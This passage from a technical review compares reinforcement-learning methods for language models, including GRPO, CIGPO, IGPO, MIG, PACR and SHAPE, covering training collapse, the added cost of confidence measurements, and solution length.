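| 150 | 0.000 | 0.471 | 100% | 6.6% |
| 200 | 0.000 | 0.518 | 100% | 12.3% |

The two methods performed equally well at step 50. GRPO then collapsed. Once every answer earned −2, all advantages were zero, so the outcome reward could not restore the format. CIGPO did not collapse, and its best result was 0.088 above GRPO's best. However, GRPO's best result came a quarter of the way through a run that later failed, so the comparison doesn't show how much CIGPO would improve on stable outcome-only training.

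Zero advantages explain why GRPO couldn't recover, but not why its share of badly formatted answers rose from 21% to 90%. The experiment tested only groups of two answers, where ties are far more common than in the usual groups of eight. It also didn't test another reward that varies within a group, such as partial credit for format. CIGPO therefore shows that a graded signal can keep training going in this setting, but not that information gain is a better source of that signal than any other. The improvement was also uneven, since the share of answers that matched the reference exactly fell from 24.2% at step 100 to 15.0% at step 200, even though F1 rose.

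The benefit for search agents looks smaller when GRPO training stays stable. In the *A²TGPO* ablation, IGPO did slightly worse than GRPO on questions that need several searches and about equally well on simpler ones.

### What the extra measurements cost

Measuring confidence takes computation that outcome-only training could use for more updates. Wang and colleagues timed MIG on text at 109 seconds per update with the probes and 102 without, a 7% increase that is too small to matter much for their comparisons. Yoon and colleagues report that each training step takes about 1.5 times as long with PACR as with GRPO on questions about images. They compare the methods after one pass through the same training data, not after the same training time, so GRPO might close a gap of less than one point if it had the extra time.

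Shorter solutions can offset some of the extra computation in training once the model is in use. SHAPE's solutions were 23% to 32% shorter than GRPO's on average, and training with PACR or PDCR also led to shorter reasoning than GRPO on questions about images. MIG may have the opposite effect. In two examples that Wang and colleagues published, its solutions took 20 and 19 steps, compared with 7 and 5 for GRPO. In the first, the extra steps completed a calculation that GRPO's solution left half finished. In the second, they introduced an arithmetic error, and only GRPO's solution reached the right answer.
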